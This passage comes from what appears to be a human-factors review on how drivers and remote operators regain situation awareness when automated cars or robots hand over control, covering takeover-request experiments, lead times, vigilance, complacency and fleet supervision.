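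*Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) reports the slowest responses to a richer display. In the study, 37 drivers each tried three interfaces for a car that drove itself in traffic jams at up to 50 kilometres per hour. One used only warning sounds. Another added an icon behind the steering wheel showing the system's state. A third added a steady blue light around the steering wheel, lights at the edges of the windscreen that pointed towards a hazard, and a vibrating seat for urgent warnings. All three used the same sounds, which removed most of the richer displays' head start.

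The takeover times were measured when the vehicle ahead left the lane and the automation, with nothing left to follow, asked the driver to take over. Drivers took control successfully in 39 percent of cases with sounds alone, 56 percent with the icon and 55 percent with the lights. Those who succeeded were about a second slower with the lights than with sounds. None of these differences was significant, but together they suggest a trade-off in which extra information takes time to read but may help some drivers understand that they need to act. Comparing average times can miss this because drivers who never take over have no takeover time.

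In the Iowa experiment, too, the bar had no clear effect on takeover time until the researchers added a chime. An always-on visual display therefore does not reliably change how quickly drivers take over after the request. The clearest gains appeared in the Iowa group with an early sound and in the Toronto thesis, where drivers had a long countdown and were allowed to act on it.

### Quality of control

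Continuous displays do better on quality of control than on reaction speed, though the results are less consistent than those for awareness. The most useful evidence comes from Kunze and colleagues, because their two groups reacted at about the same speed and then drove differently. Each driver faced one takeover, at the end of the journey. To handle it well, the driver had to notice the stopped vehicle ahead and another passing on the right, then judge where each would be in a few seconds.

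The minimum time to collision, meaning the fewest seconds that separated the car from a crash at its current speed, averaged 2.8 seconds with the heartbeat display and 1.6 seconds without it. Drivers with the display also swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared against 2.5. The two groups did not differ significantly in braking or acceleration. Plausibly, both groups reached for the controls equally fast, but those with the display had already been watching the road and knew where the other vehicles were. The long head start could also explain the difference, since a plain chime 40 seconds earlier, when the fog thickened, might have made the control group watch the road too.

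In their experiment, He and colleagues measured the smallest gap, in seconds, to the vehicle in front during a conflict. When a collision was otherwise inevitable, drivers with the traffic map kept the largest gap, followed by those with capability bars and takeover requests, then those with the basic display. The basic display had no takeover request, so the bars' advantage over it may be due entirely to the request. When the automation could cope alone, drivers with the bars and requests kept smaller gaps than either of the other groups, which fits their tendency to leave things to the car. Experienced drivers kept larger gaps with the map than with either of the other displays, and they did better with it than new drivers, even though they looked at the tablet more. They may have understood the map at a glance, which a trained robot operator might also learn to do.

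Hopkins found that drivers steered more smoothly at predictable failures with the reliability display than with the takeover request. Compared with driving with no display, the reliability display reduced the range of steering-wheel movement by 8.5 degrees more than the request did. At unpredictable failures, the quality of the takeover did not differ significantly between the two displays. The gain at predictable failures is partly due to timing, because drivers who took over before the junction only had to steer straight on, while those who waited had to pull the car back out of the turning lane. Across the experiment, the range of wheel movement was about 14 degrees smaller for drivers who took over before the failure than for those who took over afterwards. The reliability display may have helped drivers act early without making them better at recovering after a failure.

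Acting early may be the benefit that matters to a supervisor. An operator who stops the stockroom robot at 22 seconds doesn't have to catch a falling tray, and it makes little practical difference whether the display improved the operator's skill or only the timing. The distinction does matter when choosing a design, because an earlier alert might also prompt early action without a permanent display.

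Van den Beukel and colleagues' interface tests show that good support for watching can fail to help in an emergency. When two streams of motorway traffic merged and no sound played, drivers noticed the hazard signal 83 percent of the time with the windscreen lights and 41 percent with the icon. This comparison excluded drivers who had only sounds. The lights came on only when there was something to see, so the result is evidence for a well-placed signal more than for permanent visibility. On SAGAT questions about a busy junction, drivers also perceived their surroundings better with the lights than with the icon.

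The same lights did not reduce crashes when the vehicle ahead braked hard or another cut in. Drivers crashed in 15 percent of attempts with sounds alone, 13 percent with the icon and 20 percent with the lights and vibrating seat. The researchers suspect that so many signals at once startled people, and 21 of the 37 drivers described part of that interface as unpleasant. The drivers had not been introduced to the signals beforehand, which probably made them more startling. There were only 23 crashes in 144 attempts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

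## How much awareness can an operator rebuild at the handover, and how fast?

Handover-only delivery works only if the operator can learn enough between the request and when someone has to act. Drivers in most takeover experiments could at least glance through the windscreen beforehand, but a remote operator who answers a call from an unfamiliar robot may start out knowing nothing about the scene.

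### Starting from nothing

Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured how quickly people build a picture of the traffic around them. Thirty-four viewers watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the viewpoint of a driver in the middle lane. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, viewers placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

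Viewers made fewer mistakes about the number and position of the cars as the clips got longer, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. After that, extra time hardly helped with either, but mistakes about relative speed were still decreasing at 20 seconds. Viewers also glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on, which suggests that they worked out the general layout first, then studied individual cars.

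A working operator would probably need longer. Lu's viewers were all aged 20 to 31, had no other task, looked at a crosshair for five seconds before each clip, and saw the right answer after every attempt. But a takeover may not require the full layout, since a driver who has to brake for a stopped lorry doesn't need to know the position of all six cars.

In a second experiment, Lu asked 32 people to also choose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. Some clips showed the car ahead slowing to a standstill. After 9 seconds, people chose correctly in only 75 percent of the hazardous clips, although by then most viewers in the first experiment knew fairly well where the cars were. In the 1-second clips, the stopping car also kept people from checking the rear-view mirror. A visible fault could distract a robot operator in the same way. For example, an operator who sees a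 gripper drop a tray may not check behind the robot.

Lead time is the interval between a takeover request and the point at which the person must be in control. In a simulator study that Lu reviews, Samuel and colleagues compared lead times of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when driving the car themselves.

In *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, Tan and Zhang tested 12 lead times from 6 to 60 seconds. Thirty people played a number game on their phones while a video showed their car approaching a motorway exit. They then heard a tone and a spoken request to take over, and pressed the space bar when they felt able to. The video stopped at once, and they answered 12 SAGAT questions about their own car and two cars ahead. Scores were higher with lead times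 of 16 seconds or more than with 14 or less, and stopped improving somewhere between 16 and 30 seconds.

Tan and Zhang suggest that people needed longer than Lu's viewers because they had to leave the game, take in several kinds of information and decide when to take over. Hearing the message also took time. In the 6-second trial, its 15 words lasted roughly six seconds at the voice's speed of about 150 words a minute, so it would have finished as the car reached the exit.

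The 16-second threshold is approximate. The traffic and the type of exit varied between trials, and the best average score, 84 percent at 16 seconds, may partly reflect an easy scene. The analysis also excluded 35 trials in which people missed the exit.

A much longer lead time has smaller benefits. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues gave 16 drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice that they would have to drive as a traffic jam cleared. The drivers could not take control early. With 50 seconds' notice, they sped up sooner and averaged 63.9 miles per hour over the first minute, compared with 60.7 with 5 seconds' notice, but the difference had shrunk by the end of that minute. The length of notice did not significantly affect how they searched the road or how steadily they kept their lane. The researchers interpret speeding up sooner as a sign of better awareness,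 though they did not ask drivers what they knew.

#### When the operator is somewhere else

A remote operator sees the scene only through cameras. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, tested whether a different view would help. In one experiment, people answered questions about driving videos with or without a rear-view picture and sound, and their awareness was worse with the rear-view picture. In another, people made faster and more accurate decisions about 360-degree videos in a headset than on a screen.

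The rear-view result is a reason not to fill a handover screen with camera feeds. A second picture adds information, but the operator has to divide the same few seconds between the two. The headset result offers some support for the equipment that the workers in Manila use, but Mutzenich's decision task did not include the time it takes to put a headset on.

### Why the hands can be ready before the mind

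Lu also summarises a simulator study by Gold and colleagues in which drivers looked away from their other task about 0.5 seconds after the request, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. Lu's own viewers needed at least 7 seconds to work out the layout of the traffic. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that drivers can have their hands on the wheel for more than five seconds before they know what is around them.

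Grasping the wheel is the same well-practised movement whatever has gone wrong, but to understand the situation, the driver has to look for the details. Tan and Zhang describe a model of takeovers in which physical readiness develops while the driver is still gathering information. Drivers can steer before they finish gathering it, and the alert-only drivers in the Iowa experiment may have done so.

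A short takeover time is therefore poor evidence that the operator understands the situation. An operator could take the joystick and pull the robot's arm back within two seconds, but pull the tray down in the process.

#### The UK's 10-second rule

The first self-driving system approved under UK rules keeps a car in its lane on motorways and requires the person in the driving seat to take over within 10 seconds of a request. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a simulator study of how well 97 participants managed this. While the car drove itself, they watched films, played Tetris, read magazines, did puzzles, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn. After two to four minutes, a beep and a visual alert signalled them to take over, because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared. The researchers told them to do so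 as soon as they felt ready and safe, and did not mention the 10-second rule.

Many participants tried to take over driving quickly, but some needed more than 10 seconds. Even putting the lid back on a pen could delay them. People using phones often kept watching a film or playing a game as they began to drive, so they took over quickly but may not have fully understood what they needed to do on the road.

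Eye-tracking data showed that participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request. They looked mainly at the road ahead and the speedometer, and some looked to the car's display for information. Both situations called for a change of speed, not lane, so drivers had less need to check their mirrors, but those who skipped them would have known little about the traffic beside and behind them.

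The researchers suggest that participants may not have known where to find the important information, and that a display with specific details about the request could help them build awareness faster. Other experiments have tested such displays, with mixed results.

### What the content of the request adds

Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, varied the amount of detail in the request. In their online experiment, 225 people watched a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks. One group saw no request. The other eight groups saw one 11 seconds before the end, at one of four levels of detail, with or without spoken information:

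- The most abstract version contained only the need to take over and a countdown.
- The next version added the reason, roadworks ahead.
- A more detailed version included the distance, the speed limit and nearby vehicles.
- The most specific version also highlighted relevant objects in the scene.

Afterwards the researchers asked how many people were on the construction site, what the speed limit was, whether the car had overtaken a truck and what colour the vehicle ahead was. Participants answered an average of 1.45 of the four questions correctly. The group that received no request averaged 1.72, while the four groups whose request gave no more than the reason for the takeover averaged between 1.12 and 1.20, though none of the differences between individual groups was significant. Telling people that they had to take over, or why, did not improve their knowledge of the scene.

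Participants who received the most specific visual request felt better informed than those who received no request, scoring 22.5 against 16.0 on SART, a self-rating scale. Both groups had the same average score on the factual questions.

The answers about the speed limit are the exception. In two of the groups whose request included the limit, 64 percent remembered it correctly, compared with 8 percent in a group whose visual request gave only the reason. People seem to have learned the limit from the request without learning more about anything else. However, all participants had been told to watch the whole journey attentively, and none had another task. The experiment therefore tested what a message adds for someone who is already watching, and a message may add more for someone who has seen nothing.

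#### Advice on where to look

A handover request can direct the operator's attention instead of describing the scene. Large, Burnett and colleagues, in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, had 49 drivers make the same simulated commute on five consecutive days. On the fourth day, bad weather caused an emergency handover with 10 seconds' notice. Some drivers saw only an instruction to resume control. Others first saw advice to "check for hazards", with a countdown.

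About 36 percent of drivers who received the advice checked their side mirrors, but most ignored it even with a countdown in front of them. Among drivers who did not receive it, 4 percent checked the left mirror and nobody checked the right. The advice did not clearly improve driving immediately after the handover, but traffic was light and nobody had to change lanes, so drivers would have learned little of use from checking the mirrors.

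In the same experiment, some drivers had a form of continuous transparency, a display that showed the condition of the car's sensors in green, amber or red throughout the automated part of the journey. In the emergency, these drivers had looked at the road and had at least one hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner. They did not check their mirrors any more often, although the advice did affect where drivers looked. But the display also turned red at the emergency, and this additional signal may account for some or all of the 2.1 seconds.

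Drivers also had to recover their feel for the controls. On the first day, they drifted an average of more than two metres to the left within about three seconds of taking over. By the last two days, they stayed in their lane. Practice at handovers may therefore matter as much as what is on the screen, which could give trained robot operators an advantage.

#### Showing the answer instead of the situation

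Greatbatch, Dunn and colleagues tested displays that showed drivers which lanes were free (*Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles*, 2023). Twenty-one people in a virtual-reality simulator counted letters on a screen until a takeover request interrupted them, usually because of an obstacle ahead. In some runs, they saw only a simple dashboard icon. In others, a head-up display, which projects graphics into the driver's view of the road, either coloured free lanes green and blocked lanes red or showed a small overhead plan of the lanes.

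| Display | First response | Shortest time to collision | Awareness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard icon | 2.0 s | 2.1 s | 79% |
| Coloured lanes | 1.6 s | 2.5 s | 83% |
| Small plan | 1.7 s | 2.3 s | 81% |

Drivers responded faster and kept further from the obstacle with either head-up display, but their awareness scores, averaged across three kinds of sound, did not differ significantly. The test may have missed a small gain in awareness because every driver made 30 runs with similar hazards and part of the score depended on recognising which alerts had been used. A spoken "turn left" or "turn right" did not significantly change response times compared with a tone alone.

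A green lane lets the driver act correctly without working out where every other car is, which fits the SAT developers' advice for operators short of time. It also makes the driver dependent on the display. If the system misses a motorcycle and colours its lane green, a driver who knows nothing else about the traffic has no reason to hesitate.

#### What, Why and How

The order in which information appears may matter too. In *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, Chen, Li and Chen (2026) divided a takeover request into three parts: the instruction to take over ("What"), the cause, such as a broken-down vehicle ("Why"), and a recommended manoeuvre ("How"). They based these parts on the three SAT levels, although a recommended manoeuvre isn't the same as a projected outcome.

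Twenty-one drivers watched videos with 7 seconds of takeover information. Its three parts, What, Why and How, appeared either all at once or in stages, with What first, Why after 1.5 seconds and How after 3. An eye tracker recorded an average of 3.2 fixations, or pauses of the gaze, on the staged information and 6.5 when everything appeared at once. Drivers rated the staged version 78 out of 100 for ease of use, against 70 for the other. With static graphics, staging raised drivers' ratings of how well they understood the car's intentions by about half a point on a seven-point scale. With animated graphics, staging made no difference to this rating.

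Fewer fixations could mean that drivers found the information more easily, but they also had less to look at during the first three seconds. The drivers in this experiment never took control or answered factual questions about the scene, so the results are better evidence about comfort than about awareness.

Staging can also deliver advice too late in an emergency. The recommended manoeuvre appeared 3 seconds after the request, but drivers in the head-up display experiment had usually responded within about 2 seconds, so many drivers would have begun to act before they saw the advice. Staging would make no difference to a robot operator who needs 5 seconds to find the right console, because all three parts would be on the screen by then.

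Designers can also explain a takeover after it ends, an approach that Körber, Prasch and Bengler studied in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?* (2018). The explanation comes too late to help with that takeover, but it takes none of the operator's time during the emergency and might help them recognise the same problem next time.

### A time budget for reading

The useful length of a handover message depends on how much time the operator has left to read it. Suppose a robot needs a decision within 10 seconds, and the operator spends 5 of them dropping another task, finding the right robot and reaching the controls. This is plausible because gaining manual control alone took at least 3 seconds in the bolting trials. At four words a second, the operator could read 20 words in the remaining 5 seconds.

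For the stockroom robot, the message might be: "Three grasps failed. Wrapping probably torn. Tray hangs over shelf edge, left side. Lower it before trying another grip." Its 19 words cover the failure, the likely cause, the tray's position and a recommended action.

Reading all of it would use up the whole 10 seconds, however, with no time to look at the camera picture or decide whether the recommendation makes sense. A more realistic budget subtracts that time as well:

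words = reading speed × (time limit − reorienting − checking and deciding)

If checking and deciding take 3 seconds, only 2 seconds remain for reading.

| Time limit | Reorienting | Checking and deciding | Left for reading | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 5 s | 3 s | 2 s | 8 |
| 15 s | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s | 28 |
| 30 s | 5 s | 3 s | 22 s | 88 |

Eight words are enough for "Tray hangs over shelf edge. Lower it now." but leave no room for the cause. Five more seconds would more than triple the number of words, because reorienting, checking and deciding take the same time regardless of the time limit. Sending the request earlier, prompting the operator to look before control has to pass, or using a robot that can stop safely and wait would therefore help far more than carefully editing the message.

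Speech could help because it can begin while the operator is still reaching for the controls. At 150 words a minute, a voice could speak about 17 words in the first 7 seconds, twice as many as the operator could read in this example. But the operator would have to listen while searching for the right robot and might miss the beginning. Colley and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding speech to visual information, although their viewers did not have to find or operate any controls.

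This budget is only an example. Four words a second is a reasonable pace for simple prose, but an anxious operator may have to read a line twice, and a picture of the tray on the shelf edge could replace several words. An operator kept up to date by a continuous display could spend the reading time checking the scene instead.

### Which levels of awareness come back first

Tan and Zhang's SAGAT questions covered each of Endsley's three levels separately. The table averages their published scores, weighting each lead time equally.

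| Level | Example of a question | 6–14 s of notice | 16–60 s of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is that car's turn signal on? | 61% | 82% |
| Comprehension | What does that car intend to do? | 69% | 71% |
| Projection | What must you do about that car? | 63% | 71% |

Extra notice mainly helped people perceive what was there. Comprehension and projection showed no clear trend as lead time increased, although Tan and Zhang found some significant gains at these levels with a statistical model that allowed for how close people were to the exit when they took over. The scores are not strictly comparable between levels. Some comprehension questions had only two sensible answers, so people could guess, which may be why comprehension seems better than perception at short lead times.

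A short briefing can restore an operator's perception of particular facts within seconds, as the speed-limit answers show, but only of the facts that the designer chose to include. An operator who has read only that the tray is over the shelf edge still doesn't know that a customer has walked into the stockroom.

Comprehension is harder to judge because none of these experiments directly tested whether reading an explanation helped people understand the cause of a failure. Chen and colleagues measured only how well drivers felt they understood the car, and Colley and colleagues asked about visible details. An explanation such as "Wrapping probably torn" takes less than a second to read and could save the operator a long search for the cause. This assumes that the robot has diagnosed its failure correctly and that the operator can connect the cause to a suitable response.

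Projection is the level of awareness that a briefing is least likely to restore quickly. To predict what will happen next, the operator has to know how things are moving as well as where they are, and Lu's viewers were still improving their estimates of relative speed after 20 seconds. A message can include the robot's forecast, such as "tray will fall in 10 seconds". The operator can read that almost at once, but has to watch the tray for a while to tell whether the forecast is right, which uses up much of the 10 seconds.

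## What remains of the advantage when the operator looks away or watches several robots?

How much time a continuous display saves at a takeover depends on what the operator took in beforehand. Operators may stop looking at the display, look without registering what it shows, or watch it instead of the robot and its surroundings.

### Long quiet periods and reliable automation

People watching for a rare event become slower to respond and more likely to miss it as time passes, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road* (2021), a study of partly automated driving, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, then performance levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. An operator could therefore spend most of a shift at the lower level. The decline is more likely when a task demands little and the events are rare, as they probably are for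 someone supervising the Seoul delivery robots.

Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines over time. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (2021) describes two kinds of theory, one in which sustained attention uses up mental resources and another in which boredom lets the mind wander. If sustained attention wears operators out, a continuous display could tire them sooner by giving them more to read, but if they are bored, a robot's changing plans might give them something to follow.

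The decline does not appear in every experiment. In *Mind the road* (2025), drivers in a simulator also had to respond to hazards, and their response times did not change significantly overall. But their responses slowed slightly over the session when the car was partly automated and stayed about the same when they drove it themselves.

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) reports that more people detected a single failure in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than in the last 10. This was true for people doing a simple monitoring task and for people doing a complex one alongside other work. People who did only the complex task detected the failure equally well in both periods.

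Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. It is a separate problem, although the two often occur together. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people using the constant kind were substantially worse at detecting its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind.

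Poor monitoring of automation can persist even when the automated task is at the centre of the screen. In the early experiments it was at the edge, with the manual tasks in the middle, so its position might have explained the poor monitoring. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved it to the centre. Twelve people without pilot training steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while watching for failures of the automation. Those whose automation had a constant reliability of 87.5 percent still monitored it poorly, but those whose automation alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent did not. The experiment had only six people in each group and no group with the task at the edge, so it can't show how much position matters.

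A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Trained robot operators are therefore unlikely to be immune. An operator with one robot and no other tasks might monitor it well, but few companies would pay for one operator per robot.

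The largest experiment on this question found no sign that displaying the robot's changing confidence kept people alert, even though varying reliability had.

### 215 drivers, a display and an interrupted video

In the Seeing Machines experiment, 215 people sat in a stationary car while a recording of a 14-minute city and motorway drive played around them. A simulated head-up display showed short documentaries. The researchers told participants to stay ready to take over, remember the documentaries' content, and press a button whenever they saw a particular roadside sign.

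One group had only the documentaries. Another also had wing-shaped bars beside the picture. The bars grew and changed from green to red as the car became less certain. The uncertainty levels came from 18 experts who had watched the drive and continuously rated its difficulty. For a third group, the words "check environment" replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, but the sound continued. The last group had both the bars and the interruptions.

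The table shows how long people looked at the documentaries on average, based on the 209 participants with usable eye-tracking data. The right-hand column excludes periods of high uncertainty, so it covers only times when the picture was available to everyone.

| Group | Whole drive | While uncertainty was low or medium |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Uncertainty display | 512 s | 465 s |
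| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Display and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

With the display alone, people looked at the documentaries 39 seconds longer on average than the group without it, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The plausible range for the difference ran from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more.

The researchers also made heatmaps of where each group looked. People with only the display seemed to look at the documentaries for longer and at other road users later, and the gap seemed to widen during the drive. Near the end, they were clearly late to look at a pedestrian who was about to step into the road. One researcher identified these patterns by watching the heatmaps in slow motion, so they are weaker evidence than a measured difference. Together with the viewing times, they suggest that a display on its own may reduce attention to the road.

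Interruptions reduced viewing time more clearly. Some of the reduction over the whole drive was automatic, since there was no picture to watch during an interruption. But both interruption groups also looked at the documentaries less while the documentaries were playing normally, by 78 seconds with interruptions alone (p = 0.049) and 98 seconds with interruptions and the display (p = 0.007). The heatmaps showed people glancing back at the road at regular intervals after the picture returned, which the researchers call "echoes". These seemed stronger with the display, but viewing time did not differ significantly between the two interruption groups.

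The researchers suggest that the display may have reduced attention to the road because it left people to decide whether to stop watching something entertaining, and they often ignored the suggestion to stop. Green bars at the edge of their vision may also have reassured them that they didn't need to look up. The capability bars in the Toronto experiment may have had the same effect.

This result seems to conflict with the heartbeat experiment, in which a display of uncertainty shifted drivers' attention to the road. Those drivers had to look away from their tablet to check the heartbeat, and its red flashes may have prompted them to do so. The bars, however, were right beside the documentaries. A display that people can check without looking up may be more pleasant to use and therefore less likely to make them look at anything else.

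An important limitation of the experiment is that the documentaries were partly transparent and appeared on the same screen as the road, so someone who seemed to be watching the documentary could have been looking at the traffic behind it. More time looking at the road also did not clearly improve what people noticed, since the four groups did not differ significantly in how often or how quickly they noticed the roadside signs. Nobody had to take control, so the effect on takeovers is unknown. The interruptions appeared to do little harm, as the groups gave similar ratings for ease of use and remembered about as much of the documentaries.

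### Looking in the right direction

If drivers won't look up from another task, perhaps it can be displayed closer to their view of the road. *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 88 BMW employees in a moving simulator. A new symbol appeared every second, and drivers pressed a button when it was a number. About half saw the symbols on a head-up display in line with the road, and the others saw them on a tablet near the gear shift.

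The researchers also varied how much practice drivers had at taking over. Some had to take over four times during the 13-minute journey, in undemanding situations, and drive manually for 30 seconds each time. For the others, the car drove itself throughout. Every driver then came round a curve at 130 kilometres per hour and found two crashed vehicles 4.8 seconds ahead.

Drivers with the head-up display put their hands on the wheel sooner than those with the tablet. The head-up display and recent practice each led drivers to switch off the automation sooner and steer more steadily, though the effects were small to medium. Only drivers with both did significantly better than those with the tablet and no recent practice. They switched off the automation 0.55 seconds sooner, and their steering varied 37 percent less.

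The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from position or practice alone, because each group had only 19 to 25 drivers. The researchers recruited 140 people but excluded 52, mostly because of simulator errors. All the drivers had also practised the four easier takeovers before the main journey, so the experiment compared recent practice with slightly older practice.

The eye-tracking data suggest that the benefit of a display's position is limited. Drivers with the head-up display looked at it 94 percent of the time. Their eyes pointed at the road, but the task required them to attend to the symbols. They may have responded faster simply because they didn't have to look up from the gear shift, and the researchers did not test what the drivers knew about the traffic. Similarly, putting a robot's camera picture beside the operator's other work might help the operator find it faster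 without making them any better informed.

#### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied drivers who had no other task and were supposed to be watching the road. On a test track in Sweden, a car with highly reliable automation followed another vehicle for 30 minutes. The lead vehicle then swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers in this situation crashed while looking at the object.

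Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, where the experiment required it, their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told them that the automation could not handle objects in the lane, and 60 of the 76 had received detailed classroom training. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers must understand that they need to act, and that looking at the threat does not guarantee this understanding.

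Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, disappeared behind the vehicle ahead and reappeared with about 3 seconds left. Drivers who crashed generally responded later at every stage, from their first look of surprise to steering and braking. Some hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

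Afterwards, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, but 74 percent of those who avoided the object had also expected it to act or been unsure, so expectation doesn't fully explain the crashes. The two groups differed more clearly in whether they realised in time that they had to do something. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. However, they gave that rating after the event, and someone who has just hit a car may explain it by saying they trusted the automation.

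Earlier inattention may also have contributed. In an analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead during the preceding half hour. A good look at the object in the last 3 seconds may not have made up for this. However, trusting drivers may have both looked less and acted later, so the inattention may not have caused the crashes.

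A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), separates looking from acting in another way. It compares manual driving with partial automation that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. With the automation, drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision. How soon they first looked at a hazard differed significantly in only one event, and the researchers suspect that difference was due to chance.

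The drivers on the Swedish track could see the obstacle itself, which is better evidence than most displays can offer. An operator who reads that the stockroom robot has lost suction and will try again more slowly could likewise understand the message and still assume that the robot has the problem under control. This operator would answer every SAGAT question about the grip correctly. To predict whether the operator will step in, researchers would also have to ask who the operator expects to deal with the problem.

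### A fleet as planned inattention

An operator supervising nine robots cannot watch them all at once, so even a fully attentive operator looks away from each robot most of the time. How much the operator still knows about a robot depends on how long ago they last looked at it and how quickly its state changes. A simple model shows how fast that knowledge could go out of date.

Suppose that each robot's state, such as what it is holding or which step it has reached, changes at random moments and on average every 30 seconds. The chance that nothing has changed *t* seconds after the operator's last look is then e^(−t/30). If the operator looks at each robot every T seconds, the average of that chance over the whole interval is:

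average chance that the last-seen state still holds = (1 − e^(−T/30)) / (T/30)

The table assumes that the operator cycles through the robots in order, moving to the next one every 5 seconds. The last column uses the earlier example of a handover message that takes 8 seconds to read, and assumes that an operator whose knowledge is still current can skip it.

| Robots | Time between looks | Average chance that the last-seen state still holds | Chance just before the next look | Average reading time saved |
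|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 s | 0.79 | 0.61 | 6.3 s |
| 5 | 25 s | 0.68 | 0.43 | 5.4 s |
| 7 | 35 s | 0.59 | 0.31 | 4.7 s |
| 9 | 45 s | 0.52 | 0.22 | 4.1 s |
| 20 | 100 s | 0.29 | 0.04 | 2.3 s |

With three robots, what the operator remembers is usually still true. With nine, it is still true about half the time, and with 20, as in Seoul, less than a third of the time. The advantage of continuous transparency shrinks gradually as the fleet grows.

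An attention lapse has the same effect with a single robot. After a 60-second phone call, the chance that the robot is still in the state the operator last saw is e^(−2), or 0.14. This is lower than the average for 20 robots because it is the chance at the end of the lapse, when the operator's knowledge is oldest.

These figures depend heavily on how often the state changes. If it changed every five minutes on average, the chance that the operator's knowledge is still correct would be 0.93 with nine robots and 0.82 after a 60-second lapse. An operator could therefore still know where a robot is going or what it is carrying after a lapse that makes knowledge of its grip useless.

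The 8-second saving in the model is a maximum, because an operator whose picture was current just before a failure still has to learn what went wrong. In another respect, the model may underestimate the advantage, because operators don't have to look at robots in a fixed order. They can return sooner to one that is struggling if they notice that it is.

Evidence from *Attune* suggests that operators may not look at a robot when it most needs help. Twelve people each watched eight minutes of video of two real robots, with three camera views of each. Given how much time each activity took up, their gaze moved to the other robot more often than expected when it was handling objects precisely, and less often when it was driving or idle. A robot that has silently stalled looks idle, so it may attract little attention. One participant described getting bored when a robot became stuck and paying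 attention again when it seemed to discover a new object. The participants had no experience of supervising robots, and they had to talk aloud as they watched, which may have affected where they looked.

#### How long does the benefit last?

The model describes how quickly a robot changes, not how quickly a person forgets. None of the driving or fleet experiments measured how long the gain from a continuous display lasts after the operator's last look. To find out, researchers would have to vary the time between that look and the takeover. The Seeing Machines experiment comes closest to the question because it recorded glances at the road after each interruption, but the researchers did not establish how long those glances continue or test what people remembered.

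The real decline could be faster or slower than in the model. Operators who mix up two similar robots would lose accurate knowledge sooner. But an operator who has seen a robot's next steps can sometimes work out what has happened since. Someone who read at 8 seconds that the stockroom robot would next try 3 centimetres to the left could guess at 20 seconds that it was trying again. Projections may therefore stay useful longer than a display of the current state alone, as long as the robot follows its plan.

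### Watching three to nine vehicles

In the most relevant fleet experiment, 24 people monitored automated vehicles in a simulation of the area around Coventry, England. Bogg and Birrell (2025) explain in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* that earlier estimates of how many robots or vehicles one person can supervise ranged from two to 12, partly because those studies mixed monitoring with direct control. Their own participants only had to spot vehicles that needed help and assign them to another operator.

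Each person monitored three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. Awareness was highest with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People could temporarily manage nine without a significant loss of performance. With three, they tended to micromanage and often called for help when a vehicle did not need it.

The result for three vehicles suggests that more attention is not always better. Under the out-of-date-information model, the smallest fleet should do best because the operator's knowledge is freshest, but the model omits what people do with spare attention. An operator who can see every hesitation may feel obliged to respond to it.

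The optimum is well below the 20 or more robots per operator in Seoul, even though the participants never had to fix a problem themselves. Serious incidents were frequent in the experiment, at about one every ten minutes for each vehicle, or nearly one a minute with nine vehicles. An operator of more reliable robots could probably manage a larger fleet, but would also have longer quiet periods in which to stop paying attention, and 15-minute trials are too short to show much of that effect.

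#### An alert that failed to appear

Bogg and Birrell (2026) report more on how these participants decided when to step in, in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*. The screen showed a camera view from each vehicle, a timer for how long it had been stationary, and a short message giving the reason, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". A coloured border around the camera view showed the vehicle's own assessment of risk. The border was green when the vehicle was moving, normally turned amber after 10 seconds at a standstill, and was red when the vehicle could not determine whether it could move again.

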